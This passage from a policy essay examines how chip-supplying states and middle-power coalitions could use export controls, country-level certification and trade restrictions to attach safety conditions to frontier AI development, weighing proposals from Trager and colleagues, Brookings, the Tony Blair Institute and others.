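Cutting off customers gives them a reason to find another supplier, even if shipments later resume. The switch can be slow, as it was with rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronics. In 2010 China held back shipments to Japan during a dispute over a collision at sea. Japan responded by financing the Australian mining company Lynas, stockpiling rare earths and finding ways to use less of them. Its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over roughly the next decade. That was a real loss for China, but Japan still bought most of its supply there.

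In 2025 China used the same chokepoint again, this time against the United States and other countries, when it began requiring export licences for several rare earths. The US government took a stake in the American producer MP Materials that July, but new mines and refineries take years to build. In the autumn the US government suspended some of its own export restrictions as part of a trade truce, so China gained something from its leverage before substitutes arrived. Unlike the Netherlands and Taiwan, China is also large enough to withstand American retaliation.

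China is a buyer in the chip supply chain, and foreign controls gave its government a strong reason to pay for domestic production. ORF Middle East, a think tank, concludes that sustained investment can provide a way around the lithography chokepoint. The evidence for this is mixed. Chinese factories have used older machines to make better chips than many people expected, but ASML still has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Customers usually respond to a cut-off by investing in alternatives, but these take much longer to develop when the product is harder to make.

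ORF Middle East argues that friendly countries such as Japan, South Korea and India should conclude that relying on a single controlled supply chain is dangerous. But each would struggle to build a rival to ASML on its own, and a modest safety condition would give them little reason to try. They would have more reason if the supplier state kept adding conditions, or if they suspected that safety was a pretext.

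The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends that governments keep this kind of leverage within groups of allies and use it as a deterrent instead of a routine weapon. That is sensible for total cut-offs, but a safety condition has to apply to ordinary sales, or developers would have no reason to meet it. Supplier states could still keep cut-offs as a deterrent by starting with warnings and delayed deliveries, and refusing supply only after repeated violations.

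### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that governments share the burden by setting up an International AI Organization to certify whole countries, much as aviation authorities assess how well other countries supervise their airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of international standards, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States.

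If Malaysia wanted a certificate, it would pass a law requiring licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Trager and colleagues give example thresholds of 10²⁴ calculations for training a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. The 20,000 accelerators from the South Korean example would reach the training threshold in about 28 hours, so that threshold would cover far more training runs than South Korea's does. Data centres would have to account for their chips and refuse service to unlicensed developers. Malaysia's regulator could inspect companies itself or ask the new organisation to do so. The organisation would check whether the law met the international standard and whether Malaysia could enforce it.

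Certified countries would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. This would solve much of the checking problem in the ASML proposal, because TSMC would only have to know which country its chips were going to. The main drawback is that careful developers in uncertified countries would lose their supply because of their governments.

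The plan needs members with large markets, so that losing access to those markets hurts. To deny chips, it also needs the main suppliers: Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. A host state could leave and offer developers looser rules, but it would have trouble getting them new chips. A supplier state could leave and sell to countries the others refused, probably at high prices. Existing export-control groups try to prevent this with a "no undercut" policy, under which a member does not sell what another has refused to sell.

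Trager and colleagues add an option to discourage leaving. A country could keep its certificate only if its own law restricted trade with uncertified countries. If Taiwan defected, the Netherlands would have to stop sending it lithography machines or lose its own certificate. This threat would be serious because suppliers depend heavily on one another. But the arrangement could collapse if a key member left, because the others might prefer to keep trading with it.

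The United States is the most obvious member whose departure could have that effect. If it left, the other members would have to stop buying American AI services and stop sending chips to the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Few governments would accept that. The plan dates from 2023 and assumes that the leading AI states have begun to regulate. It could start with a smaller group, as Trager and colleagues suggest, and members could agree on common standards and share information about chip sales. But trade restrictions on the United States would be very hard to sustain, and exempting it would leave out most frontier developers.

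Certification could still give middle powers influence without cutting off supply. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that American and Chinese officials cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so countries with technical skill and good relations with both, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, could audit and certify systems. This would work only if both great powers wanted an outside auditor, and the auditor would have no power over a developer that refused to take part.

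### Could middle powers act together?

Campaigners against superintelligence have proposed agreements that rely more on force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict dangerous AI development and research within a coalition of states. The coalition would put pressure on other states through diplomacy, sanctions, and export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. Both the United States and China would have to join, because they have most of the developers and chips the agreement is meant to restrict. A member that secretly broke the rules could gain a large lead in AI, so the coalition would also need ways to detect violations.

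Under a related plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the superpowers. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, stop buying AI services from them, and impose harsher sanctions as non-members' research became more dangerous.

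The EU and Japan together have roughly a fifth of world output but only about 7 percent of the population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join. More importantly, the two thresholds do not ensure that the coalition would control any chokepoints beyond Europe's and Japan's. If it took effect without Taiwan and South Korea, as it could, American developers would still get new chips and memory from those two countries, at least until the factories there needed new machines.

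Washington would also try to split the coalition. It could offer South Korea lower tariffs, or Taiwan more weapons, in return for staying out. The first member to accept would get the best terms, because its departure would weaken the rest. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also discourage countries from joining. Chatham House thinks that pooling power in AI works best when states face common threats, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline. The supplier states currently disagree on whether frontier developers should have legal duties.

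Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more cautious coalition of Europe, Japan, South Korea and others, which would build shared AI capacity. Members would get access to computing power, models and government contracts in proportion to what they contributed, and would lose it if they defected. Brookings advises against using lithography, memory or other supplies to put pressure on the United States, because this would invite confrontation. It expects that even without such pressure, Washington might restrict advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage members.

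That coalition could function without American membership, though it would still buy American chips. Its purpose is to reduce dependence, and AI safety is at most a side benefit. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds the same priorities in many middle powers, where worries about dependence have so far left little attention for large-scale dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks or rogue AI agents. When the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, governments abroad worried mainly about who controlled access.

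Supplier states may therefore prefer to use their leverage to get access to AI. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a possible deal in which allies keep supplying the United States with chips and the United States keeps giving them its best models. A safety condition would compete with the request for models, which governments can justify to voters much more easily. However, a US government with far more powerful AI might no longer need its allies' chips and could break its promise.

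Washington may also object to any separate coalition. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement on AI. Under the draft, members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft appeared to target a new Chinese-led organisation but did not name China, and its wording could cover a group of allies that set safety conditions on chips. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.
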